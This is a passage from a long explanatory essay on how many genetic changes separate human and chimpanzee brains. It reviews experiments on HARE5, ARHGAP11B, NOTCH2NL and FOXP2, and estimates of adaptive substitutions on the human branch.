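The first row comes from Luo and colleagues, who used the same threshold for both species and also found 2,403 such regions in bonobos, the chimpanzee's closest relative. Whalen and Pollard report that chimpanzees also have roughly as many accelerated regions as humans do, and that these too tend to lie near genes involved in brain development. Having a lot of fast-changing DNA near brain genes is therefore not enough to produce a human brain.

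The hybrid-cell counts are the most direct comparison because they measure gene activity. Yan and colleagues grew human–chimpanzee hybrid cells into precursors of cartilage and bone, and used human–gorilla hybrids to work out whether each difference arose on the human or the chimpanzee branch. The human branch had only about 7% more changes than the chimpanzee branch. The same test in neural cells could give a different result, but only a very large imbalance would make the number of changes a good explanation.

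The limb figures, from *Complex genetic architecture underlies human hand and foot evolution*, show a larger human excess of about 22%. The human substitutions also fell, on average, at positions that had changed less during earlier evolution, so more of them may have had real effects. But the regulatory map came from human tissue, so it could miss elements that only chimpanzees use. The totals are also strangely high. They imply an average of about 41 human substitutions in each of 60,150 regulatory elements. At the normal rate, an element would need nearly 7,000 letters to collect that many, but enhancers and promoters are usually between 200 and 1,000 letters long. The ratio between the branches may still be about right, since both counts used the same method, but it would be unwise to rely on the totals.

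The amount of regulatory change on the human branch is therefore not unusual. Chimpanzees gained a similar number of changes without a comparable expansion of the cortex, so what sets the human brain apart must depend on which changes occurred and how they worked together.

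## What can a single genetic change do to a brain?

Researchers have traced very few human genetic changes from the DNA to a visible effect on brain tissue. More than 20 years after the first human genome was sequenced, Song, Greenberg and colleagues find only a handful of such cases among non-coding changes (*Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain*, 2026). These cases give some idea of how much one change can do, but they aren't a fair sample, because researchers often chose them for lying near genes that already seemed important for the brain.

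Most of the best-tested changes affect the cells that produce neurons. The cortex grows from stem cells called radial glia. As Lancaster explains, a radial glial cell usually divides into another radial glial cell and a more specialised cell, often a basal progenitor, which can divide again before it makes neurons. Because these cells multiply, a small change early on can have a large effect later. If every stem cell divided one extra time into two stem cells, the pool would double, and so would the number of neurons if nothing else changed. In principle, that would account for the twofold difference between the human cortex and that of other great apes. Lancaster thinks the cause was probably both more progenitors and a longer period of neuron production. To make the extra eight billion neurons in the 112 days or so of neuron production, the cortex would have to add almost three million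 an hour.

### HARE5 and the speed of cell division

HARE5 is an enhancer about 1,200 letters long that contains a HAR. The human and chimpanzee versions differ at 16 letters, ten of which changed on the human branch and six on the chimpanzee branch. Boyd, Skove and colleagues (2015), in *Human-Chimpanzee Differences in a FZD8 Enhancer Alter Cell-Cycle Dynamics*, picked it from a list of 106 likely brain enhancers in fast-changing DNA. The nearest gene, *FZD8*, is more than 300,000 letters away. But DNA folds, and the mouse's own version of the enhancer touched the gene's promoter in the cortex of mouse embryos, though not in the liver. *FZD8* makes a receptor for Wnt, the growth signal that also brought more HAQERs into use in cortical progenitors.

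The team first used each version to drive a gene that makes cells glow or take up a stain. Both versions were active in the mouse cortex, but the human one switched on earlier and more strongly. By day 12.5 of development, it drove 10 to 30 times as much RNA production as the chimpanzee one.

They then gave mice an extra copy of the mouse *Fzd8* gene, controlled by either the human or the chimpanzee enhancer. Progenitors took about 12 hours to complete a cycle of division in normal mice and in mice with the chimpanzee enhancer, but only about 9.2 hours in mice with the human enhancer. Shortly before birth, compared with mice with the chimpanzee enhancer, mice with the human enhancer had a cortex that covered a 12% larger area when seen from above. It also had a 14% higher density of one class of neurons, but not of another. If anything, the cortex was slightly thinner, and it didn't fold.

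Faster division increased size much less than one would expect from simple arithmetic. Over two days, a cell that divides every 12 hours could have 16 descendants, and one that divides every 9.2 hours about 37. The real gain was presumably smaller because many divisions produce neurons, which don't divide again, and because the difference in speed may not have lasted.

Some of the 2015 evidence is weak. *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* objects that the mice had an added *Fzd8* gene instead of an altered enhancer in its normal place. It also objects that the published data don't show how many copies each mouse carried or where they landed in the genome, both of which can affect how active an added gene is. Boyd and colleagues reduced this problem by using two or three independent lines of mice for each version, since the DNA would probably land in a different place in each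 line. But the enhancer is supposed to work by producing more of the gene's protein, and they found no significant difference in protein from the added gene between mice with the human enhancer and mice with the chimpanzee one, which leaves a gap in the explanation.

A 2025 follow-up from the same laboratory avoided the problem of position by replacing the mouse's own HARE5 with the human version. The Debrief reports that these mice had brains 6.5% larger than normal mice. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of changes on the human branch, because the comparison was with the mouse enhancer, not the chimpanzee one. Boyd and colleagues had found that the mouse and human versions match at only 51% of letters, so the swap changed hundreds of letters, few of which arose on the human branch after the split from chimpanzees.

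Experiments on stem cells came closer to testing the human changes themselves. Duke University's *What Makes Us Human* reports that neural progenitors multiplied less when the team gave human stem cells the chimpanzee version of the enhancer, and more when it gave chimpanzee stem cells the human version. The two versions differ by four letters in this account, not 16, perhaps because it covers a shorter stretch of DNA. An effect in both directions is much better evidence than a larger mouse brain, because the edits change only those letters. Debra Silver, who led the work, called the effects subtle. Gregory Wray, her co-author on the 2015 paper, told Duke Today (2015) that HARE5 was probably "only one piece -- a little piece" of the genetic basis for a bigger brain.

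It is also unclear whether faster cell division made human brains larger. In the Allen Institute's *Sped up evolution may have molded the human brain*, the neurogeneticist Christopher Walsh describes a study of other HARs that pointed towards slower division. *Differences and similarities between human and chimpanzee neural progenitors* compares human and chimpanzee organoids, small clumps of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. One phase of division took longer in the human progenitors than in the chimpanzee ones.

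### Genes that only humans have

A duplication can copy thousands of letters in a single event. Because the original gene still works, the copy can change and may take on a new role. Song, Greenberg and colleagues put the number of human gene duplications at about 100. About ten of these are active, appear in every human genome examined so far, and have no common mutations that would cut the protein short.

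*ARHGAP11B* arose as a partial copy of the gene *ARHGAP11A* after the human lineage split from that of chimpanzees. Neanderthals and Denisovans had it too. *The Gliocentric Brain* describes evidence that the copy gained its ability to expand basal progenitors only when a single C changed to a G. This change makes cells cut the gene's RNA in a different place, which gives the protein a new ending.

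*Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* reports that adding *ARHGAP11B* to chimpanzee organoids doubled the level of basal progenitors, while interfering with the gene's protein in human organoids reduced the level to that of chimpanzees. Other teams have added the gene to mouse, ferret and marmoset embryos, and the number of basal progenitors rose in all three.

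This is a large effect for one gene, but it is on progenitors in early development, and nobody has shown how many neurons a chimpanzee with *ARHGAP11B* would end up with. The initial difference between human and chimpanzee progenitors also depends on which cells researchers count. The comparison that found slower division in human organoids also found that the two species were remarkably similar overall, with a lower proportion of neuron-producing basal progenitors in humans.

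*NOTCH2NL* is a family of three active genes that came from a duplicated stretch of about 70,000 letters, including the first part of the gene *NOTCH2*. According to *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*, the proteins make radial glia renew themselves more often and delay neuron production. The delay enlarges the pool of these stem cells, so the cortex can end up with more neurons. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* attributes the effect to *NOTCH2NL* proteins blocking DLL1, a protein that normally dampens Notch signalling inside its own cell. The stronger Notch signal keeps the cell dividing.

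Early experiments gave conflicting results about which progenitors respond to *NOTCH2NL*. *Evolution and cell-type specificity of human-specific genes preferentially expressed in progenitors* found that the gene increased dividing basal progenitors in mouse embryos, but not the stem cells lining the brain's inner cavity. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* explains that a different team got nearly the opposite result with another copy of the gene. More cells stayed in the inner layer, and the basal progenitors didn't respond. The three proteins differ by only a few amino acids, so the dose or the timing may explain the conflict. Tests in human tissue are more direct. *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis* describes human organoids that grew smaller and matured too early after researchers deleted the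 genes.

There is also some evidence from people. Those who lack part of the *NOTCH2NL* region tend to have unusually small heads, and those with an extra copy tend to have large ones. But these deletions and duplications usually include other genes, so *NOTCH2NL* may not be the cause, or not the only one. More of the protein isn't necessarily better. *Evolution of Human Brain Size-Associated NOTCH2NL Genes Proceeds toward Reduced Protein Levels* argues that later changes to the genes lowered the amount of protein they produce, and notes that the number of copies of one of the three active genes varies among healthy people.

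*SRGAP2C* acts on neurons after they have formed. It is a shortened copy of *SRGAP2*, and its protein binds to and blocks the original protein. When researchers add *SRGAP2C* to mouse neurons, the spines, small bumps where a neuron receives most of its excitatory signals, mature more slowly and become more numerous. Song, Greenberg and colleagues suggest that *SRGAP2C* and a sister copy, *SRGAP2B*, may have helped extend the period over which human neurons mature, which lasts into the third decade of life. This is a large extrapolation from mice, whose neurons mature within weeks.

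### FOXP2 and the sweep that disappeared

*FOXP2* became famous when geneticists found a damaged copy in a large family with an inherited speech and language disorder. The normal human protein differs from the chimpanzee one by two amino acids, so those changes were obvious candidates for a role in the origin of speech. Song, Greenberg and colleagues cite experiments in which mice with the human amino acids made different calls. The human version also altered neurons in circuits between the cortex and the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help control movement.

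In 2002 Wolfgang Enard, Svante Pääbo and colleagues reported signs of a selective sweep at *FOXP2* within the last 200,000 years. A sweep happens when a favoured version of a gene spreads so fast that it carries the surrounding DNA with it, leaving unusually little variation nearby. The dates fitted the appearance of modern humans, and many people took this as evidence of a gene behind language.

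Two later findings undermined that story. Neanderthals have the same two amino acids, so the changes probably arose long before 200,000 years ago. In 2018, Elizabeth Atkinson, Brenna Henn and colleagues examined a much larger and more diverse set of human genomes and found no evidence of a recent sweep. The original signal seems to have come from the makeup of a small sample that included few Africans. Selection could still have favoured the two changes earlier, since a sweep that old would leave little trace in the variation among living people.

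Song, Greenberg and colleagues still consider *FOXP2* a likely target of selection. They point out that living people have no Neanderthal DNA in a large region around the gene, possibly because selection removed it. But the region contains other genes, and the two amino acids can't explain the missing Neanderthal DNA because Neanderthals already had them.

The speech disorder shows only that speech depends on a working copy of *FOXP2*. The chimpanzee version might work just as well in a human brain. Lancaster notes that the gene is active in more layers of the cortex in humans than in most mammals, but other primates share this pattern.

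### Silencing HARs in human and chimpanzee neurons

Reporter assays can show that a human sequence has different activity, but not which gene it controls in a neuron. In *Comparative characterization of human accelerated regions in neurons* (2025), Xiekui Cui, Yin Shen and colleagues tried to identify these target genes by silencing 20 HARs and the matching chimpanzee sequences with CRISPR interference, which shuts down a stretch of DNA without cutting it.

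The HARs had different effects. In human neurons, HAR202 reduces the activity of *NPAS3*, a gene involved in brain development. Another HAR increases the activity of *PUM2*, which helps stem cells keep their ability to turn into neurons. The team then changed individual DNA letters in 2xHAR.178 and linked one variant to higher *SOCS2* activity and more growth of neurites, the thin extensions that become a neuron's wiring.

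Independent evidence makes the connection between *SOCS2* and neurites plausible. *Regulation of neurotrophin receptor (Trk) signaling* reviews earlier experiments in which extra *SOCS2* made neurites sprout from rat tumour cells. Cortical neurons from mice with extra *SOCS2* also had more and longer neurites.

Gadye reports in *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains* that human neurons in the experiment grew several neurites, while chimpanzee neurons usually grew one. Chimpanzee neurons grew more neurites after researchers gave them human HARs. But these neurons grew in a dish, outside a brain, and more neurites early on may not produce a more complex network. Gadye also wrongly describes HARs as a big portion of the 1% difference between the genomes. HARs contain less than 0.1% of the substitutions on the human branch.

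Twenty hand-picked HARs out of about 3,000 can't show how common such effects are. Song, Greenberg and colleagues describe a broader screen that deleted 409 HARs one at a time in neural stem cells. Only 15 of the deletions affected how the cells multiplied. Because each deletion removed a whole HAR, the screen doesn't show whether the human-specific DNA letters in those 15 changed what the enhancer does. The other 394 could still matter in another cell type, at another stage of development, or for something other than cell division.

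Other studies suggest that HARs mostly adjust genes they already controlled. *So Fragile, So Human* (Marenco, Pozzolini et al., 2026) discusses an experiment that mapped the genes in contact with 1,590 HARs and 466 other enhancers in human and chimpanzee neural stem cells. About 70% of the target genes were the same in both species. These shared targets were unusually likely to have changed their activity in the human brain, whereas the targets found in only one species were not.

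### Cell shape in basal radial glia

Basal radial glia are stem cells that have moved away from the inner surface of the growing cortex. They are especially plentiful in species with a large cortex. Researchers have no access to fetal tissue from non-human great apes, so Schütze, Kolodziejczyk and colleagues (2026) isolated these cells from human, chimpanzee and gorilla organoids. Their paper, *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution*, compares how loosely the DNA was packed in cells from the three species.

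Researchers found 599 likely regulatory elements that were more open in human cells than in those of either ape, and linked them to 589 genes. Many of these genes control cell shape, and neurons use some of them to grow extensions. A progenitor with more extensions may encounter more growth signals from its surroundings, which could keep it dividing for longer.

The team disabled two of the genes, *FAM107A* and *CNGA3*, in human organoids. In both cases, fewer basal radial glia had complex shapes. Without *FAM107A*, each cell grew fewer extensions, though the extensions' length and branching didn't measurably change. These organoids also contained fewer neurons. Disabling *CNGA3* didn't significantly change any of the more detailed measurements of shape.

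The enhancers had far less effect than the genes. When the team silenced the *FAM107A* enhancer, the gene's activity fell only slightly, and the drop could have been due to chance. Silencing the *CNGA3* enhancer gave the same result. Schütze and colleagues think other enhancers probably compensate for the loss. In a reporter assay in mouse tumour cells, the human versions of both enhancers had been more active than the chimpanzee versions, but in human organoids the difference was small and not statistically significant.

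Adding *FAM107A* to chimpanzee organoids made the cells' shapes simpler, much as removing the gene from human organoids had, and didn't make the cells more human-like. The right level of activity apparently depends on what else the cell is doing, so a change that makes a gene more active could help in one species and do harm in another.

### What mice and organoids can't show

Most of the evidence comes from mice and organoids because the decisive experiment, editing a human or chimpanzee embryo and following the brain into adulthood, is ethically unthinkable in humans and nearly so in chimpanzees. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* reports that little is known about what human accelerated regions (HARs) do, and that most of what is known comes from mice.

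Mice are convenient, but their cortex is smooth and lacks some cell types that expanded in humans. Song, Greenberg and colleagues also warn that a human change may depend on other human changes. A mouse could then show a weaker effect than a human would, or none. Ferrets have a folded cortex and marmosets are primates, but both lack the rest of the human genome. Organoids can have a fully human genome, but they model early development, lack the long-range wiring of a whole brain, and have no behaviour to observe.

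Experiments can also make a change look more powerful than it is. Many tests of duplicated genes made cells produce a protein at a high level, which may have an effect that the gene's natural level wouldn't. And disabling a gene that both species have, such as *FAM107A*, can remove functions that are much older than the human branch. The most convincing test is to swap the human and ape DNA letters at their normal place in the genome, in the cells of both species. The later HARE5 work did this, but few other changes have been tested this way.

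### A few large changes or many small ones?

Adding up the effects from these experiments would be a mistake, because they include areas, cell counts and numbers of neurites, which have no common scale, and because they may overlap. Suppose two changes must work together to double the number of progenitors. Removing either one cancels the whole gain, so each appears to explain 100% of the difference, and the two together appear to explain 200%. *ARHGAP11B* and *NOTCH2NL* could be related in this way, since human organoids develop less well when either is missing.

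Some effects could also multiply. The human brain has roughly tripled in size since the split from chimpanzees. If each change made the brain 6.5% larger, as in the HARE5 mice, and the effects compounded without interfering with one another, about 17 changes would triple its size. It would take about 110 changes of 1% each, or about 1,100 of 0.1%. These are net figures, so any change that made the brain smaller would need another to offset it. The 6.5% figure is also generous, because it includes the differences between the mouse and human enhancers.

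So brain size alone doesn't require thousands of changes, but it doesn't rule them out either. The earlier estimate of 3,000 to 100,000 substitutions with a measurable effect on regulatory activity would allow for many tiny contributions. Song, Greenberg and colleagues leave the question open, and note that many useful changes probably have effects too small for experiments to detect. Laboratories are therefore more likely to find and publish the large ones. Knowledge of individual genes is also patchy. Rosas, Szombathy and Szigeti (2026), in *The effect of human-specific genetic variants on neuronal spinogenesis*, searched a list of 856 human-specific variants and could link only 36 to spines. Even for those, researchers had often studied the original gene but not the human change.

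Human and chimpanzee brains probably differ through a mixture of genetic changes with large and small effects. A few duplicated genes seem to have had large effects on neural progenitor cells. *ARHGAP11B*, the strongest candidate on current evidence, arose through only one duplication and one substitution. Most regulatory changes probably had small effects, and some offset others. No experiment has found a single change that would turn an ape brain into a human one.

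## How many of the changes did natural selection favour?

A count of active changes doesn't show how many of them natural selection favoured. An adaptive substitution is one that spread because it helped its carriers survive or reproduce. Geneticists can rarely prove that a single change on the human branch was adaptive, but they can estimate what share of a large group of changes was.

### The McDonald–Kreitman test

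The McDonald–Kreitman test compares protein-altering mutations with silent ones, which change a gene's DNA but not its protein. For each kind, geneticists count the positions that vary among living people and the positions where humans differ from chimpanzees. The test assumes that silent mutations spread only by drift, so geneticists use their counts as a baseline for what to expect without selection.

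Gayà-Vidal and Albà (2014), in *Uncovering adaptive evolution in the human lineage*, explain why the comparison can reveal selection. A favoured mutation spreads quickly, so a sample of living people will rarely catch it on the way. Once it has spread, though, it remains as a difference between the species. An invented example shows the arithmetic:

| | Silent | Protein-changing |
|---|---|---|
| Positions that vary among people | 100 | 40 |
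| Positions that differ between species | 300 | 150 |

There are three silent differences for every silent variant. If drift alone were acting, the same ratio should hold for protein-changing mutations, so 40 variants would go with 120 differences. The table has 150, so about 30 of them, or 20%, were probably adaptive. This share is called α and equals 1 − (Ds × Pn)/(Dn × Ps), where D counts differences between species, P counts positions that vary within one species, n means protein-changing and s means silent.

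Real human data can give a negative α, which is impossible for a share. Torgerson, Boyko and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary Processes Acting on Candidate cis-Regulatory Regions in Humans*, compared 13,009 genes from 35 Americans with the chimpanzee versions. In the 15 African Americans, they counted 19,070 silent variants and 15,288 protein-changing ones. At that ratio, drift alone should have produced about 45,000 protein-changing differences from the chimpanzee alongside the 56,124 silent ones. The actual number was 35,195, which makes α −0.28, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

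The most likely source of error is the assumption that protein-changing variants are harmless. A very harmful mutation soon disappears, but a mildly harmful one can persist in a few people for many generations. It adds to the variation within the species but will probably never become a difference between species. In the invented example, ten such variants would raise the number of protein-changing variants from 40 to 50 and the expected differences from 120 to 150, so α would fall to zero even though the 30 adaptive substitutions were still there.

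One remedy is to ignore rare variants, since harmful mutations seldom become common. Gayà-Vidal and Albà tried this with substitutions on the human branch alone. When they included variants whose new letter appeared in at least 1% of copies, α was −0.36. It rose to −0.14 with a threshold of 15%, to −0.06 with 30% and to 0.002 with 60%. It was still rising at the strictest threshold, so the last estimate, 0.2%, may well be too low.

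In *Factors That Affect the Rates of Adaptive and Nonadaptive Evolution*, Soni and Eyre-Walker (2022) used a statistical model that allows for mildly harmful mutations instead of removing rare variants. They applied it to 16,344 genes, using the differences between humans and chimpanzees and the variation among African people. They estimated that roughly one amino-acid difference in six was adaptive (α = 0.16) and that the rest spread without being useful.

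Even this estimate could be wrong in either direction. *Changing Population Size in McDonald–Kreitman Style Analyses* (2022) notes that human and chimpanzee populations both appear to have shrunk since the two species split. Selection removes mildly harmful mutations less effectively in a small population, so using today's variation may overestimate how many changes drift could have fixed when populations were larger, making α too low.

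Interactions between changes could make this estimate too high. *Epistasis among clustered lineage-specific amino acid substitutions in the Drosophila Trio protein* (2026) points out that the test assumes every position is independent and that selection on it never changes. But if drift fixes a mildly harmful change, selection may then favour a second change that repairs the damage. The second change is adaptive, even if the protein works no better than it did originally.

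### How many adaptive changes in proteins?

To turn α into a count, we need the number of amino-acid changes on the human branch. Torgerson and colleagues' data imply about 54,000 differences across 20,000 genes, or 27,000 if half arose on the human branch. Gayà-Vidal and Albà found an average of two changes per gene on that branch, which would make 40,000 across 20,000 genes. The earlier protein comparison that removed variants shared with chimpanzees or other primates left 33,807, so 30,000 to 40,000 is a reasonable range. The strictest version of that comparison left only 6,210.

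| α | With 6,210 changes | With 30,000 changes | With 40,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (Gayà-Vidal and Albà) | 12 | 60 | 80 |
| 0.16 (Soni and Eyre-Walker) | 1,000 | 4,800 | 6,400 |
| 0.30 (wild mice) | 1,900 | 9,000 | 12,000 |

The mouse figure comes from *Contributions of Protein-Coding and Regulatory Change to Adaptive Molecular Evolution* (2013). It is probably too high for humans, because wild mice have much larger populations, and selection works better in larger populations. An α of 0.16 gives about 5,000 or 6,000 adaptive protein changes, assuming α was the same on the human and chimpanzee branches.

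Many of these changes probably had little to do with the brain, because fighting infection seems to have been a major cause of protein evolution. Soni and Eyre-Walker cite an earlier estimate that proteins known to interact with viruses account for 30% of adaptive protein changes in humans and their close relatives, but only 13% of the total length of all proteins. They also found faster adaptation in these proteins in their own analysis.

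### Regulatory DNA

The test is harder to use on regulatory DNA, which has no obvious equivalent of a silent change. Geneticists usually compare regulatory DNA with nearby DNA that they think has no function, or with silent positions in genes. If selection has affected the comparison DNA, the estimate will be wrong.

Gaffney, Blekhman and Majewski (2008), in *Selective Constraints in Experimentally Defined Primate Regulatory Regions*, detected no adaptation in human regulatory DNA. Their estimate of α, the share of changes that natural selection favoured, was not significantly different from zero. This held even when they excluded variants found in up to 30% of copies, so mildly harmful variants probably don't fully explain the result. But they had suitable data on human variation for only 232 regions and could easily have missed a small effect.

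Torgerson and colleagues did find some adaptation a year later, in non-coding DNA that lies near genes and is similar in humans and mice. They found 4.67% more differences than they estimated harmful and neutral mutations could account for. The excess was about 12% just before and after genes but only 2% inside introns, the stretches of a gene that cells cut out before making a protein.

In *Inference of Natural Selection from Interspersed Genomic Elements*, Gronau, Arbiza and colleagues (2011) introduced INSIGHT, a method to infer natural selection on binding sites, the short sequences where regulatory proteins attach to DNA. A single site usually has too few variants to analyse, so INSIGHT pools thousands of sites and compares them with neighbouring DNA. It uses the fact that mildly harmful mutations tend to remain as rare variants, while strongly favoured ones become differences between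 species. *Genome-wide inference of natural selection on human transcription factor binding sites* (2013) applied INSIGHT to the binding sites of 78 proteins and concluded that regulatory elements contributed substantially to human adaptation.

*Genetic Variants in Transcription Factor Binding Sites in Humans* (Tseng, Wong and colleagues, 2021) reports estimates that about one in 20 recent substitutions in binding sites was adaptive, and that there was one adaptive substitution for every 8,300 letters. These figures don't quite match. At the usual rate of 0.0061 substitutions per letter, 8,300 letters would have about 50 substitutions on the human branch, so one adaptive substitution would be about 2% of them, not 5%. Selection against harmful changes would narrow the gap by reducing the total number of substitutions, but probably wouldn't close it.

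Liu and Robinson-Rechavi (2020), in *Robust inference of positive selection on regulatory sequences in the human brain*, tested for selection without using neutral DNA. They trained a program to predict how strongly a sequence binds CTCF, a protein that helps control gene activity and the folding of DNA. They looked for sites where the human changes had shifted binding further in one direction than random changes usually would. About 3.5% of 80,074 sites, or roughly 2,800, passed the test. About 1% of sites would pass by chance, so over a quarter of those 2,800 could be false positives.

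The share was highest in cell types related to the brain, but these came from the lining of the brain's blood vessels, the tissue that makes the brain's fluid, and the pigment layer of the retina. None of these are neurons, and neural cells grown in the laboratory didn't show the same pattern. The result may still reflect selection, but it provides little evidence about how neurons form or connect.

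### Why small populations hide adaptation

Drift is stronger in small populations. As a rule of thumb, selection has little effect on a mutation whose advantage or disadvantage is smaller than 1/(2N), where N is the effective number of breeding individuals. *CEGA* (2023) estimates N at about 21,000 for the human branch, which puts the threshold near 0.002%. A mutation that increases the average number of surviving children by less than that has almost the same chance of spreading as a neutral one. In a population 100 times larger, the threshold would be 100 times lower.

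A small population reduces adaptation and makes it harder to detect, because mildly useful mutations are often lost, while mildly harmful ones can become common or even fixed. *Natural Selection in Transcription Factor–DNA Interaction Motifs* (Joshi, Duchen and colleagues, 2025) compared humans, fruit flies and thale cress, a small flowering plant. In current populations, selection against changes in binding sites was generally weakest in humans, who have the smallest effective population of the three. For fruit-fly proteins, estimates of α are typically between 50% and 90%.

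A further problem with regulatory DNA is that useful changes may be scattered among far more neutral ones. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, estimate that about 91% of new mutations in active enhancers are effectively neutral. These enhancers cover more than 200 million letters, whereas mutations can change a protein at only about 30 million. At the usual rate, 200 million letters would collect about 1.2 million substitutions on the human branch. If only 1% of these were adaptive, there would be 12,000 adaptive changes, about twice as many as in proteins, yet α would be very hard to distinguish from zero.

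There are a few ways to estimate the actual number:

- **Same as in proteins.** The coverage in Technology Networks suggested that binding sites had about as many adaptive changes as genes, which would mean 5,000 or 6,000.
- **Same ratio as in mice.** In wild mice, about 80% of adaptive substitutions are in non-coding DNA, or four for every one in a protein. The same ratio in humans would give 20,000 to 24,000.
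- **One per 8,300 letters.** Applying this rate to all 200 million letters of enhancer gives about 24,000. This is probably too high, because binding sites fill only part of an enhancer.

A range of 5,000 to 25,000 seems reasonable, but the evidence is much weaker than it is for proteins. Gaffney and colleagues' result suggests that the true figure could be lower.

### Did brain genes evolve unusually fast?

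In December 2004, Bruce Lahn, Steve Dorus and colleagues claimed that selection had greatly accelerated the evolution of human brain genes. They compared 214 genes in humans, macaques, rats and mice. According to HHMI, the research institute that employed Lahn, the proteins these genes encode changed faster in primates than in rodents, and fastest on the lineage leading to humans. Genes involved in brain development changed more than those that keep neurons alive. Lahn concluded that human brain evolution had probably involved "hundreds if not thousands of mutations".

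Two years later, Wang, Chien and colleagues (2006), in *Rate of Evolution in Brain-Expressed Genes in Humans and Other Primates*, argued that the earlier study had used too few genes for comparison. Dorus and colleagues had used only 99 slowly evolving genes as a reference, which could make the brain genes look fast. Wang and colleagues sequenced genes active in the brain of a macaque and compared them with thousands of others. They measured the rate of protein-changing substitutions relative to silent ones:

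| Branch | Brain-expressed genes | All genes | Brain rate as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | About 0.16 | 0.219 | 73% |
| Chimpanzee | About 0.16 | 0.213 | 75% |
| Macaque | About 0.13 | 0.172 | 76% |

Brain-expressed genes changed faster in humans than in macaques, but so did genes in general. A smaller population would produce this pattern, because more mildly harmful changes would spread by chance. Relative to the average gene, brain-expressed genes changed slightly more slowly in humans than in the other two species, although the difference in this table could be due to chance. A second set of chimpanzee sequences showed a much clearer slowdown in humans. So there is good evidence that brain-expressed genes changed more slowly than the average gene, but weaker evidence that they slowed down more on the human branch than on the others.

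The two teams also studied different periods. Lahn's comparison covered the 20–25 million years since the ancestors of humans and macaques split, most of which came before the split from chimpanzees. In Scientific American's *Genes Expressed in Brain Evolving at a Medium Pace*, Dorus suggested that brain genes could have changed rapidly in earlier primates and then changed little in recent human evolution. If so, chimpanzees would share some of the changes that Lahn's team found.

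A gene can evolve slowly and still adapt, because selection can remove most of its new mutations while favouring a few. Gayà-Vidal and Albà found unusually strong signs of selection in genes involved in synapses and some other neural functions. One gene, *TXLNB*, had seven protein-changing substitutions and one silent one on the human branch, compared with two protein-changing variants and four silent ones among living people. This pattern suggests that selection favoured changes to the protein, but the counts are tiny, and neither *TXLNB* nor any other single gene remained significant once the researchers accounted for the thousands of genes they had tested.

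Later work makes a general acceleration in brain protein evolution look even less likely. *Comparative genomics of human brain and immune gene preservation across species* (2026) reports that genes highly active in the brain tend to be older and better preserved than immune genes or genes in general. *CEGA* found signs of selection at only slightly more genes on the human branch (1,145) than on the chimpanzee branch (1,081).

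In *Recent Adaptive Events in Human Brain Revealed by Meta-Analysis*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2013) compiled results from 27 studies and found that genes highly active in the nervous system were unusually common among recent targets of selection. But that result came from variation among living people, so it mostly reflects recent selection rather than fixed differences between humans and chimpanzees.

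The evidence on regulatory DNA fits Lahn's view better. Torgerson and colleagues found that selection was more likely to have favoured changes near genes active in the fetal brain. HAQERs, as a group, also show signs of past selection. Brain proteins may have stayed unusually stable while selection changed when and where some of them were made.

### Adaptation without many fixed differences

Selection can also change a trait through small shifts in frequency at many positions. Suppose 1,000 positions affect brain size, and at each one, half of the copies in the population carry a version that adds one unit. If selection raises that share to 55% at every position, the average person gains 100 units, because each person has two copies of each position, yet no fixed differences result. Selection could produce the same gain by taking 100 of the positions from 50% to 100%, which would create 100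 fixed differences.

Over millions of years, drift would fix one version or the other at each of the 1,000 positions. The version that adds to brain size would become fixed at about 550 of them, instead of the 500 expected without selection, but the total number of fixed positions would be the same. If the useful version was the newer one about half the time, the McDonald–Kreitman test would find no excess. INSIGHT would probably miss this kind of adaptation too, because it treats weakly favoured changes as neutral.

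*Genetic architectures of brain-related traits are shaped by strong selective constraints* (2026) reports that mutations at more positions affect brain-related traits than other traits, and that the known variants have small effects. A larger brain could therefore have evolved partly through shifts in the frequency of such variants, which would barely show up in a list of fixed differences.

A neutral change can also affect the brain. "Neutral" only means that the change makes almost no difference to how many surviving children its carriers have. A mutation might make a neuron grow a little differently without changing anyone's chance of survival, and drift could then spread it to everyone. Zhang, Fang and Huang found more than 6,000 binding sites that had changed faster in humans, other apes or Old World monkeys (*Transcription factor binding sites are frequently under accelerated evolution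 in primates*, 2023). These sites tended to lie near genes involved in development, but there was good evidence of positive selection for only one group of them. The changes in the others may not have been adaptive, but could still have altered how the body or brain develops.

### A range for the human branch

The human branch probably has between 1,000 and 35,000 adaptive substitutions. The lower figure comes from applying an α of 0.16 to the strictest list of protein changes and assuming almost no adaptation in regulatory DNA. The upper figure combines the highest protein estimate with the highest regulatory one. About 10,000 is a sensible middle figure, with roughly half in proteins and half in regulatory DNA. That is 0.06% of the 17 million substitutions on the branch. These estimates leave out insertions, deletions and duplications. Haldane's cost of selection provides a separate check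 on whether so many changes could have spread in the time available.

Nobody has measured how many of these affect the brain. The importance of viruses and the slow change in brain proteins suggest that the brain accounts for a modest share of the protein changes, while the evidence from fetal brain genes suggests that it accounts for a larger share of the regulatory changes. If the total is 10,000 and the brain's share is between a tenth and a half, selection favoured about 1,000 to 5,000 substitutions that affect the brain. The range for the share is a guess, and many of those substitutions probably affected other organs too.

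## How fast can natural selection add information to a genome?

Comparisons of DNA suggest that selection favoured about 10,000 of the substitutions on the human branch. If the split was 6.5 million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, the branch has had about 260,000 generations, so 10,000 adaptive substitutions would mean one every 26 generations. The estimate must be too high if selection could not have worked that fast. Biologists have calculated several limits on the speed of selection, some in substitutions and others in bits. Among the limits in bits, the strictest is thousands of times lower than the loosest.

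### Haldane's cost of selection

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated the best-known limit in 1957, in a paper reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990). He started from the difficulty breeders have in selecting for many qualities at once. His example from nature was the peppered moth. Where smoke had blackened the trees, birds could halve the share of pale moths in a day. If ten other independent traits had come under equally strong selection, only one in 1,024 of the original type would have survived, and the species would presumably have died out.

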